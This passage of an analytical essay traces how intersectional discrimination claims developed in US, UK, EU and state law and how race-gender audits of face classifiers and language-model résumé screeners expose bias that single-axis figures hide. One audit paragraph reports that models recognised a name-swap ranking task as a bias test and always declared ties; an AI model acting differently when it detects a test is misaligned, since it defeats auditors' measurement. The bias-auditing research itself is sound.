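Crenshaw had no reason to discuss immigration status or language in her 1989 article. She discussed them in the later one because particular rules made them matter. An analyst who sorted women only by ethnicity would have misunderstood the shelter's English requirement, under which the shelter could have accepted a Latina who spoke fluent English while turning away a Polish woman who spoke none. As Crenshaw points out, nobody has to intend such harm. Often a new burden falls on people who are already vulnerable for another reason.

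This is good evidence that Crenshaw added the other axes in response to the problem, but weaker evidence that she chose race and sex that way. She chose those two in advance, though she says that class and sexuality are often as important. The shelters she studied were in minority communities, so she could not compare them with shelters that served mostly white women. The two-year marriage rule also applied to immigrant wives of every race. She argues, plausibly but without figures, that the women least able to use the waiver were the most likely to be women of color. Someone who began with the threat of deportation might have put immigration status first, then money and ability to speak English, and added race after checking who failed to get waivers.

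In the second article, Crenshaw was no longer discussing what a plaintiff could claim under Title VII, so she was free to give class more attention regardless of the article's subject.

### The selection rule, reconstructed

Neither article gives a rule for choosing axes. The questions below are reconstructed from Crenshaw's approach in both, and she might not accept them as a summary of her method.

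1. Which decision or rule causes the harm, and what do people need in order to satisfy it? The shelter required English, and the immigration waiver required documents.
2. By which traits has the institution sorted people, now or in the past? At General Motors and Travenol, these were race and sex.
3. Which existing disadvantages make the rule harder on some people? At General Motors, past exclusion had left Black women with little seniority.
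4. Which of these traits does the law cover? A lawyer may have to work within the statute's list, but a researcher studying the harm does not.
5. Which traits might everyone be overlooking? Crenshaw borrows a method from the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, who calls it "asking the other question". Faced with what looks like a gender problem, for instance, Matsuda would ask where the racism is.
6. Who is worst off within the chosen group, and does the analysis still describe them? If it doesn't, the trait that sets them apart may be another axis.

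The last question matches an objection Crenshaw makes to William Julius Wilson's *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987). Wilson, a sociologist, linked the growth of Black families headed by women to the loss of unskilled jobs for Black men. He took account of race and class, but he began his proposals with returning Black men to the family and mentioned day care and job training for single mothers only in passing. Crenshaw thought a better plan would also support the women already heading these families.

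Occasionally, the last question reveals no reason to divide the group further. General Motors laid off every Black woman it had hired after 1970, so splitting that group by age or religion would have revealed no difference in who kept a job. Usually, though, a decision affects some members of a group worse than others, and repeating the question keeps turning up new axes.

The 1989 article does not set out these steps or any other procedure. It contains no guidance on what evidence to collect about each axis or how to settle a disagreement about whether an axis matters.

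Crenshaw's argument also does not rank the axes. She rejects the idea that fighting racism should take priority over fighting sexism, and she gives no weights to the six factors in her basement analogy. That makes her advice to start with the most disadvantaged hard to apply. For example, a poor white woman who uses a wheelchair is disadvantaged by class, sex and physical ability, and an older middle-class Black woman is disadvantaged by race, sex and age. Counting factors puts them at the same level. But the white woman is clearly worse off if they apply for a job in a building without a ramp, and the Black woman is worse off if the employer hires only young white people.

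In the article, Crenshaw also doesn't say where to stop adding axes. In a footnote to the story about the club, she remarks that one could easily add class to race and sex. In the 1991 article, she writes that the concept "can and should be expanded" to include class, sexual orientation, age and color. She also notes that violence between women in lesbian relationships needs a more focused analysis than she has room for, and she doesn't suggest that sexual orientation matters less.

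## Which combinations of characteristics has the law recognised since?

American appeals courts have allowed Black women, Asian women and women over forty to sue under Title VII as distinct groups, though plaintiffs have found it harder to win these cases than to bring them. A few legislatures later wrote combinations of characteristics into statutes or into the rules for testing hiring software.

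### Black women as a group

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a non-profit agency in Harris County, Texas, from 1967 to 1974. She applied for several promotions, and nobody disputed her testimony that each job went to either a man or a non-Black woman. In April 1974 the agency advertised two vacancies for field representatives, and she discovered that it had already appointed a Black man, Eddie Jones, to one of them on an acting basis.

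The trial court rejected her race claim because Jones was Black, and her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. Like the St. Louis court in the General Motors case, it did not consider whether the employer discriminated against Black women.

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (Randall, 1980), the appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether the employer had discriminated against Jefferies as a Black woman. The majority read the "or" in Title VII's list of characteristics as covering any or all of them. It also noted that in 1964 the House of Representatives had refused to add the word "solely" before "sex". Finally, it reasoned that if courts put Black men and white women in the same protected class as Black women, Black women would have no remedy against an employer that discriminated only against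 them.

The majority also relied on "sex-plus" rulings, which concern employers that treat women with some further trait worse than men with the same trait. The best known involved Martin Marietta, a company that refused to hire women with preschool-age children but hired men with them. An appeals court found this lawful because the company had added a second criterion and so was not discriminating by sex alone. A dissenting judge pointed out that employers could then exclude women by requiring only women to have, for example, a minimum shoulder width. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 1971. Other courts struck down a ban on married stewardesses and the firing of single women who became pregnant. They refused to extend the idea to men who objected to rules about hair length, because hair length is neither an unchangeable trait nor a basic right like marriage.

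The majority found it "beyond belief" that Title VII could protect women with young children but not Black women, when the statute lists race but not parenthood.

Randall wrote the court's opinion but disagreed with her two colleagues on this point, and explained why in a footnote. The sex-plus cases each combined sex with a trait that Title VII does not list, so courts could simply compare, for example, mothers of young children with fathers of young children. A Black woman can be compared with Black men or with white women, but the earlier cases gave no guidance on what either comparison would prove. Randall also noted that the employer had not filed a brief and that the trial court had made no findings on the combined claim. She wanted the trial court to address the problem first.

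She was right that the sex-plus cases did not settle the matter. But her objection was only a reason to wait, and it did not address the majority's point about Black women having no remedy. The majority solved this by treating Black men and white women as outside Jefferies's group. Eddie Jones's promotion had defeated Jefferies's race claim, but it could now help her combined claim because the agency had chosen someone outside her group. The agency could still win by showing that Jones was better qualified.

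### A limit of two

Six years later, Hogan (1986), a trial judge in Washington, accepted this reasoning in *Judge v. Marsh* but limited it. Rosabelle Judge, a Black woman who worked on equal employment for the US Army in Germany, claimed that the Army had rated her too low and passed her over for promotion. Hogan agreed that race discrimination is no less harmful when it is aimed only at women. But he feared that recognising every combination would turn employment discrimination into a "many-headed Hydra", and that employers could hardly make a decision without attracting charges. He therefore allowed a plaintiff to add only one further protected characteristic to the first.

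Only ten of the 26 possible combinations of Title VII's characteristics are pairs, so the limit removes the other 16. It also brings back the problem that *Jefferies* had solved. Suppose an employer hires Black Muslim men, Black Christian women and white Muslim women, but never Black Muslim women. A rejected Black Muslim woman cannot show discrimination against Black women, Muslim women or Black Muslims, because the employer hires some of each. She would need to combine all three characteristics to show discrimination.

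Hogan himself gave a reason to doubt the danger. He wrote that recognising a new group does not change the employer's obligation to give a lawful reason that is not a cover for discrimination. An employer with such a reason can give it whichever group the plaintiff names.

The limit did not affect Judge's case, because she had combined only two characteristics, and as a trial court's ruling it did not bind other courts. She lost on the evidence. A selection panel gave her 131 points, against 133 for the Black man who got the job and 147 for a woman who had turned it down. Sherian Cadoria, a Black woman on the panel, testified that race and sex had played no part. Judge's statistics on Black women in senior grades used too small a sample to show a significant difference, as in Tommie Moore's case against Hughes Helicopters.

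### Combining the evidence

Marguerite Hicks became a security guard at the Gates Rubber Company in Denver in 1980. Two of the thirty guards were Black, and she was the only Black woman. Witnesses said a supervisor used racial slurs, and the trial court found that he had twice touched her sexually without her consent. Harassment violates Title VII only if it is severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive place to work. The trial court found that Gates had not kept an openly racist workplace, and it treated the touching as boorish but outside the statute.

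The appeals court agreed that the racial incidents were too few to support a claim on their own. But Holloway (1987), in *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Company*, held that the trial court should have considered them together with the sexual harassment when deciding how hostile the workplace was. The plaintiffs in the earlier cases had needed a court to recognise a group, whereas Hicks needed a court to assess all the incidents together instead of separating the racial from the sexual ones and finding each set insufficient.

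The appeals court described the racial incidents as occasional, which means that some had occurred. A dissenting judge therefore overstated the trial court's finding in objecting that it had found no racial hostility to combine with anything else. However, the company won again when the case returned to the trial court, as the Tenth Circuit recorded in Hicks's second appeal.

### Why an Asian woman's claim cannot be split

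In 1987 Maivan Clech Lam, who was born in Vietnam to French and Vietnamese parents, was one of about 100 people who applied to run the Pacific Asian legal studies programme at the University of Hawaii's law school. Mari Matsuda, whose method of "asking the other question" Crenshaw later borrowed, first chaired the appointments committee and placed Lam among her top two. When Matsuda went on leave, a man the court calls Professor A. took over. A colleague testified that Professor A. was biased against women and Asians. There was also evidence that another professor wanted a male director because of what he described as Japanese cultural prejudices. Lam was one of four finalists, but Professor A. spoke against her, and the faculty cancelled the search without hiring anyone.

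The trial judge ruled for the university on this search without holding a trial, mainly on the ground that Professor A.'s prejudices could not be attributed to the university or its dean. The judge also followed the single-axis pattern by considering race and sex separately. In the judge's view, the dean's interest in an Asian man who applied late suggested no racism, and the faculty's job offer to a white woman in a second search suggested no sexism.

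In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), Reinhardt rejected both reasons. The faculty controlled hiring and had only fifteen members, so one person's bias could decide the result. The lower court judge had also treated racism and sexism as if they could be measured separately, with Asian men and white women as the model victims. Reinhardt wrote that trying to "bisect a person's identity" often distorts what happened to her. Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women face. For instance, an employer who expects Asian women to be deferential might reject one for a director's post but appoint an Asian man or a white woman.

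Lam had also claimed discrimination by national origin, but Reinhardt's reasoning on combinations covered only race and sex. "Asian women" is a broad group, and a faculty that welcomed Japanese women might still have rejected a Vietnamese woman. The appeals court sent Lam's claims about the first search back for trial. It upheld the university's win on the second search, in which each member of a new committee had independently left Lam off the list of candidates.

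*Lam's Legacy* reports that commentators often call *Lam* the "high water mark" of intersectional law under Title VII. The decision went further than *Jefferies* mainly because Reinhardt explained how discrimination against an intersectional group could arise. In *Jefferies*, Randall's colleagues had based their argument on the wording of the statute and the risk of leaving Black women unprotected.

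### Adding a trait that Title VII does not list

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, rather than Title VII, protects workers aged forty and over from age discrimination. In January 2013 Affinity, which had just taken over a casino in Colorado, laid off many of its workers while advertising 59 open positions. Eight women and one man, all at least forty, sued. The women claimed, among other things, that Affinity had discriminated against women over forty, but the trial court held that Title VII did not allow such a claim.

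In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC*, Lucero (2020) held that women can bring a sex discrimination claim based on the combination of their sex and age. The opinion quotes Crenshaw's warning against assuming that someone who discriminates by sex treats all women alike. It also cites a field experiment with 40,000 job applications, which found much stronger evidence of age discrimination against older women than against older men. Lucero reasoned that if an employer dismisses older women and keeps older men, the women's age cannot explain the difference, so the dismissals are sex discrimination. *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* (2021) notes that no other federal appeals court had taken a position and that trial courts were divided.

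The ruling also changed the test, which had required a plaintiff to show that her employer treated a whole subclass of women worse than the matching subclass of men. A month earlier, in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Supreme Court had said that Title VII is about individuals rather than groups, and gave the example of an employer who fires women for supporting the Yankees but tolerates male fans. Lucero concluded that an older woman only has to show that she would have kept her job had she been a man of the same age. She must still specify the added trait, as the casino workers did by repeatedly referring in their complaint to people aged forty or older.

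An older woman loses under this test when an employer hires only young men, just as a Black woman loses under the "but for" test when an employer hires only white men. Her Title VII claim fails because the court finds that the employer would not have hired an older man either, and her claim under the age statute fails because it finds that the employer would not have hired a younger woman either.

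Title VII partly avoids this problem. Since 1991 a plaintiff has been able to win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she cannot get damages or the job. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the age statute does not allow motivating-factor claims. Lucero mentioned the test but did not need it.

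The casino workers also won only part of their appeal. The court revived the women's disparate impact claim under Title VII, along with the age claims, but upheld the dismissal of their claim that Affinity had deliberately targeted older women.

No court in these cases listed approved combinations. Under the EEOC's compliance manual, which Lucero quotes, a claim can rest on two or more protected characteristics, even if different statutes cover them. The Supreme Court decided none of these cases, but its emphasis on individuals supports them. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. So the white man in Crenshaw's footnote could sue as a white man on the same terms as a Black woman suing as a Black woman, which answers the St. Louis judge's worry that Black women would have greater standing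 than anyone else.

### How often combined claims win

Crenshaw's three cases could not show how plaintiffs usually fare. To find out, researchers took a random 2% sample of more than 50,000 federal employment opinions from 1965 to 1999 in the legal database Westlaw. The sample contained 686 opinions from trial courts and 328 from appeals courts. The researchers recorded who won each case, what the plaintiff alleged and, where the opinion mentioned it, the plaintiff's race and sex.

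The researchers counted a claim as intersectional if the plaintiff alleged discrimination by two or more of race, sex, age and national origin. Plaintiffs with such claims won 15% of the time, compared with 31% for other plaintiffs. They then adjusted for features such as the type of court, the length of the opinion and the number of decisions the plaintiff was challenging. For otherwise identical cases, they predicted that plaintiffs would win 13% of the time with an intersectional claim and 28% with a claim about one characteristic.

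They also looked at the plaintiffs themselves, whatever they had alleged. The table gives the predicted chances of a complete victory.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31% | 38% |
| Nonwhite | 15% | 11% |

White women's win rate was seven points higher than white men's, while nonwhite women's was four points lower than nonwhite men's. If being a woman had helped nonwhite plaintiffs as much as white ones, nonwhite women would have won 22% of the time, twice the figure in the table. When the researchers left out the combination of race and sex, they found little difference between men and women.

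These four figures are uncertain because the researchers could not establish a single race for the plaintiffs in 60% of the opinions and identified only 60 plaintiffs as white. Judges mostly mention race when a case is about race, so the white plaintiffs in the table may be an unusual group. The difference between 15% and 31% does not have this problem, because opinions nearly always record what the plaintiff alleged.

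Sceptics attribute that difference to weak cases, because a plaintiff with poor evidence may allege everything she can think of. One federal judge compared such claims to "throwing spaghetti at the wall". To test this, the researchers looked at plaintiffs who challenged more of the employer's decisions, such as pay as well as promotion, as they expected desperate plaintiffs to do. These plaintiffs won somewhat less often, but the effect was much smaller than the penalty for intersectional claims, and accounting for it did not shrink that penalty. Plaintiffs who added a different kind of allegation, such as retaliation for complaining on top of race discrimination, were only slightly disadvantaged.

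This makes the spaghetti explanation less likely to be the full account, but does not rule it out. The number of decisions someone challenges is only a rough guide to the strength of her evidence. Retaliation is also a poor comparison, because it can be easier to prove than discrimination and may rescue a case that would otherwise fail. The sample omits cases that settled early, and if employers settle the strongest intersectional claims, the ones that reach a judge will be weaker.

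Another problem with the definition is that someone who says "my employer dislikes Black people, and also dislikes women" counts as making an intersectional claim, even if she does not allege that the two interact. Kotkin (2009) writes in *Diversity and Discrimination* that the EEOC's intake procedures ensure that many people file claims on several grounds without evidence for each. Workers fill in intake forms about their various identities before they have had much chance to learn why their employers acted as they did.

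One result does suggest that the way courts handle these claims is partly to blame. Section 1981, a civil rights statute passed after the Civil War, covers race but not sex. The legal scholar Peggie Smith had argued that when a Black woman sues under both Section 1981 and Title VII and loses her Section 1981 race claim, judges tend to drop race from her Title VII claim too, leaving only a sex claim. The researchers found the pattern that would be expected if Smith were right.

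| Predicted chance of complete victory | One characteristic | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two-statute combination | 30% | 19% |
| Title VII and Section 1981 together | 37% | 10% |

Using both statutes appears to help plaintiffs with claims about one characteristic but hurt plaintiffs with intersectional claims. Poor evidence alone would not easily explain this difference, though the statistical support for it was weak until the researchers controlled for more features of the cases.

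Kotkin looked at summary judgment, in which a judge ends a case before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Employers won 25 of 26 such decisions (96%) when workers sued on several grounds, compared with 73% in employment discrimination cases generally. The sample was only these 26 decisions, from two federal districts in New York. If employers' real success rate had been 73%, they would have won at least 25 of the 26 about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. However, the 73% comes from other studies, and Kotkin did not compare these cases with single-ground claims in the same courts.

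Kotkin argues that by then courts had mostly accepted such claims as legitimate, but the claims were hard to prove. The more traits a worker combines, the fewer colleagues share them all, and the further her lawyers must search for evidence about similar people. When the workplace is too small for statistics, Kotkin suggests that lawyers use social science research on stereotypes of particular groups, such as older Black women.

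The figures also bear on the fear of a Hydra. In the 1970s and 1980s, intersectional claims appeared in fewer than 10% of discrimination opinions. By the late 1990s they appeared in over a quarter, and the researchers estimate that the number rose from under 100 a year to more than 1,000. Hogan was therefore right to expect many more such claims, although discrimination cases of all kinds were increasing too. But employers usually won, so liability did not increase as much as lawsuits did.

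### Statutes that mention combinations

British legislators limited combinations to two characteristics, as Hogan had. Section 14 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 would let people sue over direct discrimination (roughly the British equivalent of disparate treatment) based on a combination of two characteristics. It lists age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation, which make 21 pairs. It leaves out pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership, although the Act protects them elsewhere. A Black woman would not have to prove race and sex discrimination separately, which the Court of Appeal had required of an Asian woman in *Bahl v Law Society* (2004).

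Parliament passed the section, but ministers never brought it into force. In 2011 the government announced that it would not do so, saying this would save businesses £3 million a year. In 2025 a Labour government asked the public for evidence on combined discrimination while preparing new legislation on race and disability.

Since January 2025, under Senate Bill 1137, California's bans on discrimination in work, housing, schools and businesses have expressly covered any combination of protected characteristics, with no limit on how many. Legislators presented this as a clarification of existing law and endorsed the ruling in *Lam*. The main benefit for plaintiffs is that they no longer need to persuade a judge that the claim exists, but the statute does not address the problem of having too few people in some combined groups to analyse.

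The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly to the St. Louis court in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A gay man challenged a pension rule that gave nothing to a surviving partner unless the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until he was over 60. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination either.

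The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with one or more other protected grounds, namely racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law. It would not have helped the Irish pensioner, because sex must be part of the combination. The directive does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. That protects workers from having to tell an employer about their religion or sexuality, but it means that the pay gaps companies report will compare only women with men, so a disabled woman who claims that she is underpaid as a disabled woman will often have no figures for other disabled women.

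### Rules for automated decisions

New York City requires some of those figures for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must report results for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and the groups formed by combining them, such as Hispanic women, and the employer must publish a summary.

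The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. For the employer who selected 70% of Black men and white women but 30% of Black women and white men, the impact ratio is 1.00 (50/50) by race and by sex, but 0.43 (30/70) for Black women. The EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests, which the agency has moved to withdraw, treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible disparate impact. New York's audit would reveal the problem, but the city sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool that does badly.

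The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which among 400 applicants is any group with fewer than eight people, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. The rule affects combined groups most. If Native American applicants are 3% of the data and half are women, the auditor has to calculate a ratio for Native Americans but can omit the ratios for Native American women and Native American men. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combined groups, so several may drop out of a small audit. The exception is statistically reasonable, because one more hire among seven people moves the selection rate by 14 percentage points, but it also means that the smallest groups get the least scrutiny.

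The audit does not cover age, disability, religion, sexual orientation or any other characteristic. There is a practical excuse for leaving out disability, since federal law generally stops employers from asking applicants about it before a job offer. Age is easier to find out or estimate, and a tool that rejected women over forty, much as the Colorado casino allegedly laid them off, could pass New York's audit.

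Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems covered a longer list of traits. As passed, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination based on age, disability, race, religion, sex and several other traits, including limited proficiency in English, which kept a woman out of the shelter in Crenshaw's second article. It did not require companies to test the traits in combination. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected to the cost and difficulty of complying.

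Federal policy has moved away from this kind of testing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows, arguing that they push employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 developed the same argument. Testing combined groups strengthens this objection, because an employer anxious to avoid any disparity would have to balance 14 more selection rates, in addition to the nine for the separate sex and racial or ethnic categories. But Title VII does not require employers to equalise those rates, and it lets them keep a practice that the job requires. Workers harmed by software that nobody designed to discriminate may also have no claim other than disparate impact.

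The change threatens some combined claims more than others. Jefferies and Lam alleged disparate treatment, which the order does not affect. The women from the casino had only a disparate impact claim reinstated under Title VII, and anyone challenging a hiring tool over its selection rates would usually need to bring the same kind of claim. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims, but the EEOC is less likely to help them.

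A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025 and mentions intersectionality by name. It directs agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI, and under that heading it lists intersectionality, critical race theory and unconscious bias among the concepts that developers might build into a model. Its supporters can reasonably say that a government chatbot should not present a contested social theory as fact. The order treats intersectionality only as something a model might promote in its answers, not as a reason to compare selection rates for Black women with those for other groups. It applies to models that federal agencies buy, so it does not stop a private employer from making that comparison or excuse one in New York from publishing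 it.

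## What do combined axes show about AI systems that single axes hide?

Testing two axes together shows which group a system treats worst, and that group has differed between systems. In 2018, commercial software misread the faces of darker-skinned women far more often than those of any other group. In several later tests of AI models that judge job applicants, the models treated Black men worst.

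### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the 500 people in one collection released by a US agency. So Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament.

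The researchers sorted the faces by gender and skin type instead of by race. Racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people in the same category can have very different skin tones, so a test on Black Americans might include mostly lighter-skinned people. Skin type also matters for technical reasons, because default camera settings suit lighter skin and photographs of darker faces may be badly exposed. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and the rest as darker.

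The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each program labelled with the wrong gender.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
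| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

The single-axis figures here show large gaps, unlike those for the hypothetical employer, whose rates cancelled out. But they are misleading about who is affected. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so its higher error rate for darker skin came entirely from women. At Microsoft and IBM, darker men and lighter women both had higher error rates than lighter men. Adding both increases to the rate for lighter men predicts error rates of 7.7% and 18.8% for darker women, far below the actual 20.8% and 34.7%. An engineer with only the single-axis figures might have collected more photographs of darker-skinned people, ended up with mostly men, and barely reduced the errors.

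Image quality might explain some of the difference in error rates, because 87% of the lighter faces came from Europe and 97% of the darker ones from Africa, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were of similar quality for everyone. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of them were lighter women, but if the program's true error rate for lighter women had also been 23.8%, the chance of it labelling all 27 correctly would have been less than 0.1%.

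*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. This suggests that naming the companies helped. However, the follow-up reused the original photographs, so it does not measure how much the new versions improved on other faces.

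### Language models as recruiters

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out similar résumés under different names. Researchers now test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the same way.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. They put first names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women on 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of résumés that each model rated most similar to the description. Each comparison between two groups involved 27 tests, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models.

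Black men's names fared worst. They did worse than white men's names in all 27 tests and worse than Black women's in 18, and better than Black women's in four. The separate results for race and gender don't show this. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%, with no significant difference in the rest. Anyone who saw only those results would probably guess that Black women fared worst, and Wilson told Science News Explores, in *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, that this had been one theory.

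Men did better than women overall, yet among both Black and white names, women did better than men more often than the reverse. Counting tests this way shows which group was ahead in each one but not by how much, so the counts aren't enough to work out the overall result.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the size of each gap in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They downloaded 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and randomly recombined the work histories, education and skills to make about 361,000 fictitious ones. They gave each résumé a name that signalled one of the four groups and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. Because the qualifications were random, the groups' average scores should have been nearly equal if names made no difference.

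The table shows scores relative to white men, after adjustment for qualifications.

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | |

Being Black lowered a man's score and raised a woman's. Averaged over men and women, the race gap was only 0.074 points, a quarter of the gap between Black and white men and too small to be significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who tested race alone would have reported no clear racial difference. Testing gender alone would have shown that women scored 0.452 points higher than men, but not that the gap was three times as large among Black candidates as among white ones.

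These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, but they can affect who is hired when an employer uses a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates would be hired. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than comparable white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

For the version published in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher. It is inconsistent about Black men, saying in one place that most of the models scored them lower than white men and in another that all five did. The published abstract says "many".

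The way lawyers define groups could hide such a pattern. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If its software behaved like GPT-3.5 in this experiment, the figures for all Black applicants would show almost no difference, and those for women would show an advantage. Detecting the pattern would require separate figures for Black men, just as separate figures were needed for Black women at General Motors.

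### Audits from 2026

The largest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It asked each model whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either axis.

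Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four groups but reported results for race and gender separately. The published totals are consistent with GPT-5.4-mini either treating the four groups alike or favouring Black women and marking down Black men by similar amounts, as GPT-3.5 nearly did when An and colleagues tested it.

GPT-3.5 also favoured men in one of the two experiments and women in the other. An and colleagues asked it to score candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. It said yes to 91% of candidates in the yes-or-no task, so a name could make a difference only for the few it was likely to reject. The direction of its bias depends on the question, and it is the only model from 2023 in the audit, which weakens the claim that models went from favouring men to favouring women after 2023.

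Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings.

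When the models ranked four copies of an application that differed only in the applicant's name, they declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually recognised it as a test for bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a test that always produces a tie gives no information about bias, so the researchers had to rely on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality.

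The names in this audit covered eight combinations of race and gender, but the 36 comparisons covered only four groups, so they could not test every combination. The newer models in these two audits show small gaps or none by race and by gender, and any gaps mostly favour women and Black candidates. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar slight preference for women and non-white candidates. It is unclear whether the newest models still mark down Black men.

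Sometimes combining the axes adds little. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five older models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, and men's estimates were higher within every racial or ethnic group. Differences by race were less consistent. An auditor who tested gender alone would have correctly concluded that men received higher estimates, but would have needed the combined figures to show that this was true of every group.

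### Finding the worst-treated group

Race and gender were useful axes in nearly all of these audits, but auditors could not infer from them which group would do worst. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 gave Black women the highest scores of the four groups, while in Keita and colleagues' it estimated lower salaries for women than for men. An auditor who chose race and gender for good historical reasons but checked only whether Black women were worse off would have cleared the system An and colleagues tested.

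An auditor who took Crenshaw's basement image literally would make the same mistake. Her broader claim that discrimination can be specific to a combination of characteristics is a reason to examine Black men separately, but it doesn't predict how they will fare. Wilson and Caliskan also cite earlier research that gave reason to expect bad outcomes for Black men in particular. It concerns employers who associate Black male job seekers with crime, a stereotype that affects Black women less.

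Nobody has established why the models behave this way. An and colleagues suggest that the training text may carry stereotypes about Black men, or that developers' attempts to correct some biases may have introduced others. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect these corrections. If developers correct for sexism and racism separately, Black women could benefit from both corrections, but neither team tested this.

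Comparing results with those for résumés without names can show whether a model marks one group down or marks another up. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used this method for six combinations of race and gender, and the results varied by model, type of résumé and group. In one setting, a version of Gemini penalised only Black men. That result was exploratory and uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so it is more a reason to test again than evidence about Gemini.

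### What names and skin tone can stand for

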